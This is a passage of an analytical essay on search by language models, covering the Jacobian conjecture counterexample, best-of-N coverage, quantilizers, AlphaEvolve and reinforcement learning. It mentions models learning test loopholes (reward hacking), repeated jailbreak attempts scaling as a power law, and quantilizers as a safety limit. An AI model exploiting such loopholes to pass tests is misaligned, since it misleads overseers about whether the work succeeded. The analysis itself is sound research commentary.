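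Kronfeldner concludes that large parts of the debate are "much ado about nothing", and this is mostly correct. Both sides accept that knowledge shapes ideas and that many ideas fail anyway, but they disagree about whether to call the result "blind". Two factual questions remain. One is whether the mind runs a large hidden search before an idea becomes conscious. The other is how far knowledge narrows the search in a given case, and how much it leaves to testing.

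### From random mutations to language models

The strength of guidance is easier to study in a computer program, because programmers can change the generator and the selector separately. They can also apply the biologists' test for undirected variation by changing the task and checking whether the generator proposes different things before any selection.

A simple *genetic algorithm*, which makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, makes the same kinds of change whatever the task, so its variation is undirected. A language model's proposals vary with the task, because the model reads a description of the task and has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing had already passed some kind of selection, since programmers keep code that runs and journals try to publish valid proofs. When the model writes a proof, the standards that will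 decide whether the proof succeeds have already influenced what the model proposes, so its variation is guided by Kronfeldner's test. The same is true when a language model generates the mutations in an evolutionary search, as in AlphaEvolve.

The guidance comes from the task description and from human precedent, which may differ from what the selector rewards. A language model asked for a sorting program tends to write one that sorts, even if the tests would also accept one that doesn't. Random mutation favors neither kind of program. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's tendency by training it on what the selector rewards, including any loopholes, which is how the model in Lyu and colleagues' experiment could learn to answer with a brace.

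Guidance may also make search less radical. Kronfeldner reports an observation by Margaret Boden, a philosopher who studied computer creativity, about a program that the artist William Latham used to make pictures. Because expert knowledge constrained the program's mutations, it produced less radical variants than an unconstrained genetic algorithm would, though an artist could develop them step by step. What language models can discover depends heavily on whether they are similarly conservative. A 2026 result suggests that guidance does not always keep a model close to what experts expect.

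### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns *polynomial maps*, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how it stretches or squeezes space around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places, so you can work backwards from output to input within a small region. In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can always be completely reversed by another polynomial map.

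The answer is no in three dimensions and above. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the refutation to 19 July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample. He had found it with the company's language model Claude Fable 5. The map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

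y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this with a few lines of arithmetic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

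The map is easy to check, but finding it by unguided search would have been close to hopeless. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why two days later on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has degree seven, meaning that the powers of the variables in its highest-degree term add up to seven, so its determinant could have a degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. The map's three components have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total, so there are far more conditions than free choices. Tao concluded that such a map was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

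This is strong evidence against a search that tries coefficients without regard to structure, but much weaker evidence about one that begins with a good idea, as the Dutch mathematician Arno van den Essen demonstrated. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how someone could have found the counterexample without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the fact that no component of a reversible map can be a product of simpler polynomials. He therefore chooses x + x²y + x³z as the third component, because it factors as x(1 + xy + x²z). Any map that contains this component and has a constant nonzero determinant must be a counterexample.

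He then assumes that z appears in the other two components only to the first power. This makes the determinant a quadratic in z, so he can first make the z² part vanish, then the z part, and finally make what remains a constant. Whenever he has a choice, he takes the simplest option. These steps reduce a problem with some 1,300 conditions to a few pages of algebra. In the end he has to find one unknown number, which turns out to be −2/3, and the result is Alpöge's map in slightly different coordinates.

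Van den Essen already knew that a solution existed, and a colleague's remark about the third component of Alpöge's map gave him his starting point. Without that knowledge, each of his simple choices would have been a guess that might fail. For example, a theorem from 1955 rules out the two-variable version of his opening, x + x²y, in two dimensions. Four decades of expertise guided his search but also led him to assume at first that a three-dimensional counterexample containing x + x²y itself was too much to hope for. He later found that a small change of variables produces one.

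Other mathematicians explained the example geometrically within days. In Tao's version, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three inputs can share an output. Tao worked this out after seeing the answer, so his explanation, like van den Essen's algebra, is not a record of how the model found the example.

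It is less clear how Alpöge and the model reached the map. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with prompting the question, and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Van den Essen, who received the example within hours, found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at it, apart from the use of AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Mathew said people could check the result, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment.

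The model's search was almost certainly guided, given Tao's count and the way language models learn. How strongly depends on how many approaches the model tried and abandoned, and on how far Alpöge steered it. If the model reached the map on its third attempt, it would have relied mainly on what it had learned, but testing would have mattered much more if it needed 100,000 attempts.

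## How far wider sampling can reach in one round

A model that needs 100,000 attempts to find a solution has a much lower chance of success on each attempt than a model that needs three. If the attempts are independent, that chance and the number of attempts determine coverage and limit how often any selector can succeed.

Let p be the probability that one draw is a solution. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so all N draws miss with probability (1 − p)^N, and

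coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the earlier example, the generator writes a sound program once in 10,000 draws and a loophole program once in 1,000. The table shows the chance of drawing at least one candidate of a given kind, and adds a third, far rarer kind.

| Kind of candidate | p | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole solution | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |
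| Sound solution | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Very rare candidate | 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

While Np is well below 1, coverage is close to Np, so ten times as many draws give nearly ten times the chance. A 50% chance takes about 0.7/p draws, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. After 100,000 draws, the search will have produced around ten sound programs and 100 loophole programs, and the selector has to tell them apart.

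### Why average coverage rises slowly

Researchers usually report coverage as an average over many problems, which rises much more slowly than the formula might suggest. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports results from drawing up to 10,000 solutions per problem from models that are now old. One small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one draw and 7.1% with 10,000. If p had been 0.02% for every problem, 10,000 draws would have solved about 86% of them.

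The discrepancy arises because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage, but they give 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average p into the formula overstates coverage whenever p varies. Extra draws add little coverage on problems that the model solves half the time, since a few draws are usually enough, or on problems that it solves once in a million draws.

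On a single problem, each further draw reduces the chance of still having no solution by the same factor, so failure falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this problem by problem, but found that average failure usually fell as a *power law*, in which it takes ten times as many draws, not a fixed number more, to reduce failure by a given factor. (They measured failure as the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the unsolved share once coverage is high.)

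Let p be the probability that a single draw solves a given problem. After N draws, a model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/N and almost none of those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N. Ten times as many draws lower that boundary by a factor of ten and solve only the problems in between. If the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share is proportional to N^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times as many draws cut the unsolved share to about half, and 100 times as many cut it to about a quarter.

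Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of p has a tail of this shape near zero. They also studied repeated attempts to *jailbreak* models, or get them to comply with harmful requests, and found that coverage followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception because the attacks succeeded on every request within the budget. It had no tail of very hard requests, and its average rose faster than any power law.

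*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n draws per problem do not determine coverage beyond n, however many problems the benchmark contains. Forecasting coverage beyond n therefore also requires an assumption about how many problems have a very small p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes such forecasts from a small number of draws per problem and checks them against 10,000 withheld draws for each. The assumption may work well from 100 draws to 10,000, but it is a weak basis for predicting the results of a billion draws.

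Sampling alone also cannot distinguish a very small p from zero. The Pythia models, a family of research models, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 draws per problem. For any one problem, we would expect that result if p were zero, but also if p were one in 100,000, because all 10,000 draws would then fail about 90% of the time. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited draws, but this makes little difference to anyone with a finite budget.

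Research problems may often have a tiny p because one attempt has to get several things right. If two independent steps each succeed once in 1,000 tries, both succeed together once in a million. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), a paper on training models for scientific discovery, gives a similar explanation for why brute-force sampling levelled off while many of its test cases were still practically out of reach.

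### A limit that no selector can escape

Suppose a certain kind of output has probability p in each draw. It could be a brilliant proof or a piece of sabotage. One round returns one of its N draws, so it can return this kind of output only if at least one draw is of that kind. The chance of that cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual draws, which is p added up N times. Therefore

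probability of returning it ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

The proof makes no assumption about how the selector chooses. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) states the tighter bound, 1 − (1 − p)^N, explicitly for selectors that know everything about the problem. The looser bound, Np, holds even if the draws are not independent, as long as each has probability p of being the kind in question.

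If p is one in a billion and N is 1,000, the search returns that kind of output at most once in a million runs, even if the selector always picks it when it appears. A search would need about 690 million draws to have an even chance of finding it. The bound applies to each search separately, so people who run a million such searches could expect to see one.

The same paper gives a bound in the other direction. If each draw has a given fault with probability p, all N draws have it with probability p^N, and the selector then has to return a faulty answer. When 99% of a model's answers have the fault, ten draws all have it about 90% of the time, but 1,000 draws almost never do. Wide sampling can therefore avoid a very common fault much more easily than it can find a very rare success, provided the selector recognises the fault.

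In the bound, p is how often this generator produces the output in response to this prompt, not how unlikely a person thinks the output is. The estimate for move 37, for example, was about human players, so it should not be used as p. The bound also assumes that the system returns one of its original draws unchanged. If the selected candidates shape another round, p can rise from round to round, which lets iterated search exceed the limit.

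### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using a similar limit to make AI systems safer. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action may choose something bizarre and harmful that happens to score well. A *quantilizer* starts with a *base distribution* of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each is. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

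With q = 0.1, actions in the top tenth become ten times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. The expected amount of any harm the scoring rule overlooks is therefore at most ten times what the base distribution would cause. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives this bound and the corresponding factor of 100 for q = 0.01.

Best-of-N has the same kind of cap. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that it makes no output more than N times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore both have a cap of ten. The quantilizer always chooses from the top tenth of outputs, while best-of-10 returns something lower about 35% of the time, when none of its ten draws lands in the top tenth. According to *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Taylor proved that no method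 gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer under the same cap.

The main weakness is that the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, but the paper also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. Suppose the base distribution is the program generator from the earlier example, and the selector ranks loophole programs above all others. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 then returns only loophole programs. Raising q to 0.1 limits them to 1% of the results, but it also limits sound programs to 0.1%. A cap loose enough to let the quantilizer reliably return a rare good solution also lets it reliably return any bad one that is at least as common and scores as well.

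Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limited optimization of this kind will lose too much performance to be worthwhile. That seems right for hard problems. Quantilizers make more sense when ordinary actions are already nearly good enough.

The guarantee also requires that whatever the score leaves out can only make an action worse. If it can also make an action better, enormous hidden losses in the base distribution may be offset by equally large hidden gains, and a quantilizer could keep the losses while dropping the gains. *when to use quantilization* concludes that only plain imitation has a guarantee in that case.

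Repeated decisions weaken the protection further, because the factors multiply. Ten decisions in a row, each with a factor of ten, can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of actions by ten billion. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but has to assume that the costs are independent.

### When samples repeat one another

A model's 1,000 samples can contain far fewer than 1,000 different ideas, even if the draws are independent. A loaded die that nearly always lands on six repeats itself too, though no throw affects the next. The coverage formula still holds, but p is very small for every answer except the few the model produces most often.

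Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *HypoSpace* that if a model's K favourite answers have a combined probability of α, N draws produce on average at most K + N(1 − α) different valid answers. For example, if ten favourites take up 99% of the draws, 1,000 draws yield at most 20 different valid answers on average.

HypoSpace is a benchmark of problems that have many correct answers. In one task, the model sees what happened when someone disturbed parts of a network, and proposes causal links that would explain it. In another, it proposes stacks of blocks that match a view from above. A third asks for logical rules that fit genetic observations. The researchers listed every valid answer in advance, so they could measure three things exactly:

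- *validity*, the share of proposals that fit the observations
- *uniqueness*, the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal
- *recovery*, the share of all valid answers that the model finds.

The models were usually asked for as many proposals as there were valid answers. On both a causal task and a block task, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid, so a test of correctness alone would have given all three full marks. But they recovered only 71%, 72% and 58% of the 160 valid answers on the causal task, and 75%, 65% and 79% of the 125 on the block task.

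Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models keep returning to a narrow set of answers, but independent draws would miss many answers even from a generator with no favourites. If 160 answers are equally likely, 160 draws recover about 63% of them on average, and five of the six results are better than this. With only 27 valid answers, GPT-5 recovered nearly 99%, which independent draws would almost never do. Chen and colleagues describe the samples as independent, but in the generation step they describe, the model is given its earlier proposals. The results are therefore better read as a measure of how often models repeat themselves when they can see their earlier proposals, and they would probably repeat themselves more if they couldn't.

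More proposals did not reliably help. On the hardest genetic task, tripling their number changed recovery by −1.4 percentage points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model had found any of the complex rules before, but Grok-4 found 17% of them when prompted separately for answers at each level of complexity. These prompts improved overall results for four of the seven models and worsened them for the other three, one of them badly. A new prompt can make some answers easier to find by raising their probability p, but it may lower p for others.

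Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, provide cleaner evidence about independent draws. They counted how many usefully different results each model and setting produced on practical tasks such as designing molecules and repairing software. In four of the five tasks, the leader after one attempt no longer led at the full budget. In molecule design, Qwen3.6-27B led after one attempt, but GLM-4.7 had found more distinct molecular structures after 20. The model most likely to be right on the first attempt may therefore be a poor choice for a broad search.

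Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the problems the first still fails. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, so the two models mostly struggled with the same problems.

Samples can also be made more varied by penalising them for resembling one another, as in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). On 61 school mathematics problems that the ordinary method never solved, this raised coverage with ten samples by 54 percentage points, but there was no gain on problems the model already solved fairly often. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose those 61 problems for the earlier failures on them, but it came on the problems where repetition would do most harm.

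### Knowledge and sampling as separate factors

These results allow a numerical approach to Gabora's question of whether variation or selection is responsible for success. Suppose unguided guessing would find a solution once in a trillion draws, and a trained model finds it once in 10,000. A round of 10,000 draws from the model then has a 63% chance of containing the solution. The model's knowledge has improved the odds by a factor of 100 million, and repeated sampling has improved them by a further factor of about 6,300.

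Gemma-2B's coverage of programming problems rose more than 300-fold through sampling alone. Supporters of Campbell's view can fairly argue that the second factor required no foresight. The model could not identify which of its 10,000 drafts would work, and without testing it would nearly always have returned one that failed.

For very rare solutions the critics have the stronger case, because drawing N samples multiplies the chance of success by at most N. AlphaCode drew up to a million samples per problem, but if p were one in a trillion, that many samples would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of including a solution. The bound also sets a minimum for p. If a single round of 1,000 draws returns a given kind of answer half the time, p must be at least one in 2,000, however improbable the answer looks to an expert. The Jacobian counterexample fits this reasoning only loosely, since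 nobody has shown that the model found it through independent attempts.

Increases in p come mostly from training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that best-of-N succeeds only if the trained model gives good answers enough probability, which they call coverage. They also find that a common measure of how closely a model matches its training data can keep improving while coverage gets worse, so a model that predicts text better does not necessarily search better.

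Training data may also matter more than model size. Brown and colleagues tested the Pythia models on the same programming problems as Gemma-2B, with the same tests and 10,000 draws. No Pythia model solved any of the problems, although the largest is several times the size of Gemma-2B. The researchers suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training.

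## What repeated rounds of selection add

The Np bound applies to each round of an iterated search, but p can rise from one round to the next.

### A strategy with three steps

Suppose a strategy has three independent steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any one draw. All three appear together once in a billion draws, so best-of-N needs about a billion draws on average. An iterated search needs about 3,000, or 1,000 for each step, if the selector picks out a candidate with each new step and the generator then works from that candidate. Keeping the first step raises the chance of completing the strategy in one draw from one in a billion to one in a million, and keeping the second raises it to one in 1,000.

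Cziko's bank-card thief would benefit in the same way if the cash machine showed whether each digit was right. The thief could then work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000.

The selector can make some mistakes. If it overlooks the first step half the time, finding that step takes about 2,000 draws instead of 1,000. But partial progress has to raise the score. If only the complete strategy scores, a candidate with one or two of the steps gets the same score as any other failure, and the search again needs a billion draws. If the first two steps score only as a pair, the search needs about a million draws for the pair and 1,000 for the last step. The number of draws therefore depends mostly on the longest run of steps that must be found together before the score improves.

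The search does worse if an early step toward a solution lowers the score, because the selector then removes the candidates on the right path. Researchers call such a scoring rule *deceptive*. Campbell made this kind of complaint about the Logic Theorist, because its similarity rule excluded proofs that begin by moving away from the goal.

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley responded to this problem with *novelty search*, which ignores the goal while it searches. In their best-known experiment, a simulated robot had to get through a maze. Rewarding robots for ending up close to the exit produced robots that ran into dead ends beside it. Lehman and Stanley instead rewarded robots for ending up in places earlier robots had not. Robots can keep reaching new places only if they learn to get around walls. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit far more often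 than rewarding closeness to the exit did.

Novelty search still selects candidates, using a measure of difference that someone has to choose. A closed maze has a limited number of places to end up, so a search for new ones eventually reaches the exit. Most spaces of programs or proofs, by contrast, contain endless candidates that are new but useless. The maze result shows that following a misleading score can be worse than searching without a goal, but it is weak evidence that novelty alone would find a difficult proof.

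A more common remedy is to change the score to give near misses partial credit. Georgiev and colleagues did this when searching for the largest number of cylinders that can all touch one another. They scored the distances between cylinders, because counting the cylinders in valid arrangements would have given no credit to an arrangement that was almost right. The search became faster and more successful with the distance-based score.

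Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit differently in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. They wanted to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting entirely in ones. Each program in their search produced two grids. The first earned credit for its ones only if it followed the rule. The second could break the rule, but scored higher the fewer violations it had relative to chance. The search settled three previously unknown values and gave lower bounds for 41 other open cases, at a cost of less than $30 per case. All the runs used both grids, so the results do not show how much the partial credit contributed.

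### How AlphaEvolve works

A run of AlphaEvolve goes as follows:

1. The user supplies a few simple starting programs, a prompt that can include advice, and an evaluator, which acts as the selector.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and gives them to a language model, which writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program for a limited time and scores the result.
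4. The higher-scoring programs become the basis for the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

Searching among programs has an advantage over altering the mathematical object directly, because many elegant objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre ones in which a search might get stuck often do not. But a call to a language model takes vastly more computation than, say, adding a link to a network. AlphaEvolve therefore usually runs in what Georgiev and colleagues call *search mode*, in which each program is itself a search method. A program might have 100 seconds to improve the best object found so far, during which it can test millions of candidates. Early in the run, this favours programs that explore broadly, and later it favours programs that make fine adjustments, so a series of specialised programs often produces the final object.

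In *generalizer mode*, the language model writes a program that has to work for problems of every size, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. This is harder but can reveal a general pattern. For one problem, a second AI system proved that AlphaEvolve's construction always works, and a third turned the proof into a form a proof checker could verify.

### What AlphaEvolve found

The table gives some of the cases, out of 67, in which AlphaEvolve beat the best known result.

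| Problem | Better if | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 |
| Autocorrelation constant, upper bound | lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation constant, lower bound | higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
| Difference bases, upper bound | lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

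The autocorrelation constants concern how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some limit, and the aim is to keep the set small.

The sphere problem shows how a score can reward partial progress towards an exact requirement. The program had to place a fixed number of spheres around a central one, and the evaluator added up how far the spheres overlapped. A score of zero meant a valid arrangement, but any reduction in overlap improved the score, even if the arrangement was still invalid.

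Further rounds of selection improved AlphaEvolve's bound on the second autocorrelation constant. A quick experiment first raised the bound to 0.8962. Two other mathematicians then independently reached 0.9016, using methods that follow the slope of the score. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also arrived at slope-following methods within hours. It combined them with other techniques to reach 0.961, with a function made of 50,000 flat pieces.

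People contributed a good deal to these results. AlphaEvolve could not improve the difference-basis bound until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. On another problem, it found only fairly weak constructions until they told it how good a construction was possible, without saying how to build one. It then improved at once and eventually matched the known result. Georgiev and colleagues also report that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users. Both the language model and the person writing the prompt therefore guided the variation.

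But too much guidance may narrow the search. On one of the autocorrelation problems, runs that used only the strongest language model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas were generally worse but added variety. However, the weaker model was not good enough for the hardest constructions.

They conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics" that need the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight. This fits the three-step example, because a combination of standard ideas can often be improved a little at a time. Their conclusion applies to the system they used in 2025, not to iterated search in general.

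### Evolution against repeated sampling

AlphaEvolve's results do not show that the repeated rounds were necessary, because the same language model might have done as well by writing thousands of independent programs. Researchers have often compared the two methods at the same number of proposals, but each proposal in an evolutionary search takes more compute because the model has to read earlier programs before it writes a new one.

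*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods at equal cost. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. The study covered three evolutionary methods and five tasks: two geometry problems and three problems about scheduling or routing in computer systems. Each method was run 40 times on each task, for 200 rounds per run, with the same language model, GPT-5 mini. For comparison, the model also wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task from the task description alone.

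An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and an independent program between 4,000 and 6,000. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling therefore made about six times as many attempts. Evolution won by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs, and sampling was slightly ahead in one, though that difference could have been chance. Evolution won the other three pairs by 23–28%, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. One apparent fivefold win for evolution shrank to 2% when the researchers reran the programs, because the winning program had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

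Oved and colleagues' explanation for the difference between tasks is similar to the three-step example. In the Heilbronn problem, editing a good arrangement keeps improving it for many rounds, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is nearly as good and takes much less computation. Five tasks are too few to establish this, but it is sensible to check whether repeated editing helps on a task before building an evolutionary system for it.

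The comparison probably understates what evolution can do, because it covers only about the first fifth of the evolutionary data, the point at which the researchers ran out of independent programs. By then, doubling the number of independent programs added between nothing and 3.6%, while evolution was still improving. A percentage is also a poor measure of a discovery, since going from 592 to 593 spheres is a new mathematical result but a gain of less than 0.2%.

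Results from a single run can also be misleading. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on a routing task. One of the evolutionary methods came last when each method had one run, and first when each had 40. The best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget for one scheduling task, one method did best with four runs of 196 rounds and another with 36 runs of 22 rounds. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best division without trying many.

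*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) shows how easily repeated rounds can get credit for results they didn't produce. The system beat ten records for packing circles into a square, but the simple program it started from had already beaten all ten before the language model proposed anything. The next 14 rounds raised the total score by about 1%. Nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost about $5 of the $27.72 spent on the model. The old records also look weak. The record for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, although adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it.

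### The NOVA model

In AlphaEvolve the language model stays the same, and only the programs it reads change. If a system also retrains its model on the candidates the selector accepts, success in one round can make other discoveries less likely in the next. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this mathematically as a loop in which a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, and the system adds these to a store and retrains the model on it.

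They prove that such a loop eventually finds every valid item in a finite domain if four conditions hold: the store never loses a discovery, the verifier accepts nothing invalid, the verifier gives every valid item a reasonable chance of acceptance, and the generator keeps giving undiscovered items a real chance of appearing. Retraining can break the last condition.

In their model, retraining changes the probability of each possible output x as follows:

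new probability ∝ (current probability)^ρ × (base probability)^(1 − ρ) × e^(γs)

Here, s is the score that x receives from the store, for example 1 if the verifier has already accepted x and 0 otherwise, and γ is the strength of the reward. The *base distribution* is a fixed reference, such as the original model. ρ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much the new model follows the current one rather than the base.

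If ρ = 1, the base plays no part, and the advantage of early successes compounds. Suppose one accepted answer makes up half of all draws, another valid answer appears once in 10,000 draws, and each retraining doubles the odds of the first answer relative to everything else. With 100 draws a round and no retraining, the second answer would appear about once every 100 rounds. With retraining, its probability falls so quickly that it has about a 97.5% chance of never appearing, however long the search continues. Avestimehr and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

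*Anchoring* means setting ρ below 1, so that each retraining pulls the model part of the way back towards the base. If the search starts from the base distribution, no probability can move by more than a factor of e^C in either direction, where C = γL / (1 − ρ) and L is the largest difference between two scores. With the same doubling and ρ = 0.7, this factor is about ten. The probability of the second answer therefore never falls below about one in 100,000, so the search will eventually find it.

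The limit also applies to increases in probability. An output with a base probability of one in a billion can never become more common than about one in 100 million, even if the selector rewards it every time. Anchoring strong enough to prevent lock-in may therefore also prevent much of the increase in p that makes repeated rounds worthwhile. It also doesn't help with outputs that the base gives zero probability. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest that human guidance can help by directing the search somewhere new, as it did with AlphaEvolve.

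Even a well-anchored search slows down. Suppose the valid items follow a power law, so that the j-th most common one appears with probability proportional to j^(−α), where α is greater than 1. After S accepted valid draws, the search has probably found the items expected to appear at least about once, which are roughly the first S^(1/α). Finding D different items therefore takes a number of draws proportional to D^α. If α is 2, finding ten times as many items takes 100 times as many draws, because the extra draws mostly return items already found.

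The law assumes that a steady share of the draws is valid and accepted. Avestimehr and colleagues do not claim that every field follows a power law. The model also treats discoveries as separate items, so it leaves out cases where one discovery makes the next easier, as in the three-step example.

Mistakes by the verifier matter more as the search goes on. For each real new discovery, the number of false acceptances is roughly

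(false-positive rate × share of draws that are invalid) / (acceptance rate for valid items × share of draws that are valid and new).

Suppose 90% of draws are invalid, and the verifier accepts 1% of the invalid draws and all of the valid ones. False acceptances then stay at 0.9% of all draws as the search continues, but real discoveries become rarer.

| Share of draws that are valid and new | False acceptances per real discovery |
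|---|---|
| 9% | 0.1 |
| 0.9% | 1 |
| 0.09% | 10 |

The verifier is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but the easy discoveries have run out, and most of what looks new is now wrong. If the system retrains on these mistakes, the generator produces more of them. Avestimehr and colleagues conclude that verification has to improve as discoveries become harder, unless the share of invalid draws falls just as fast. A proof checker avoids the problem as long as the formal statement matches what its author meant.

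### Can reinforcement learning find what the base model cannot?

Reinforcement learning retrains the generator on its own successes, so it could in principle move a language model far from where it started. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether this happens in practice in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where the model tries problems whose answers a program can check. They compare the trained model with the *base model*, the model before this training.

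*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

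Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but cuts the second to 0.001%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has a 1% chance of solving the second.

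A wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number, so lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. To check, Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest school mathematics questions they had answered correctly. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They also found that the base models were already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows its range. Training on the output of a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range.

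Part of the explanation is that the training gives no partial credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems the model never solves provide no signal to learn from, although these problems most need new methods. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training compares answers in groups of eight, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, more than 99% of the groups contain no success.

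The main reply to the finding by Yue and colleagues is that the training was too short. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which prolonged training produced models that could solve tasks the base model failed even with many attempts. If that is right, the finding holds for the training methods and durations Yue and colleagues tested, but not for reinforcement learning in general.

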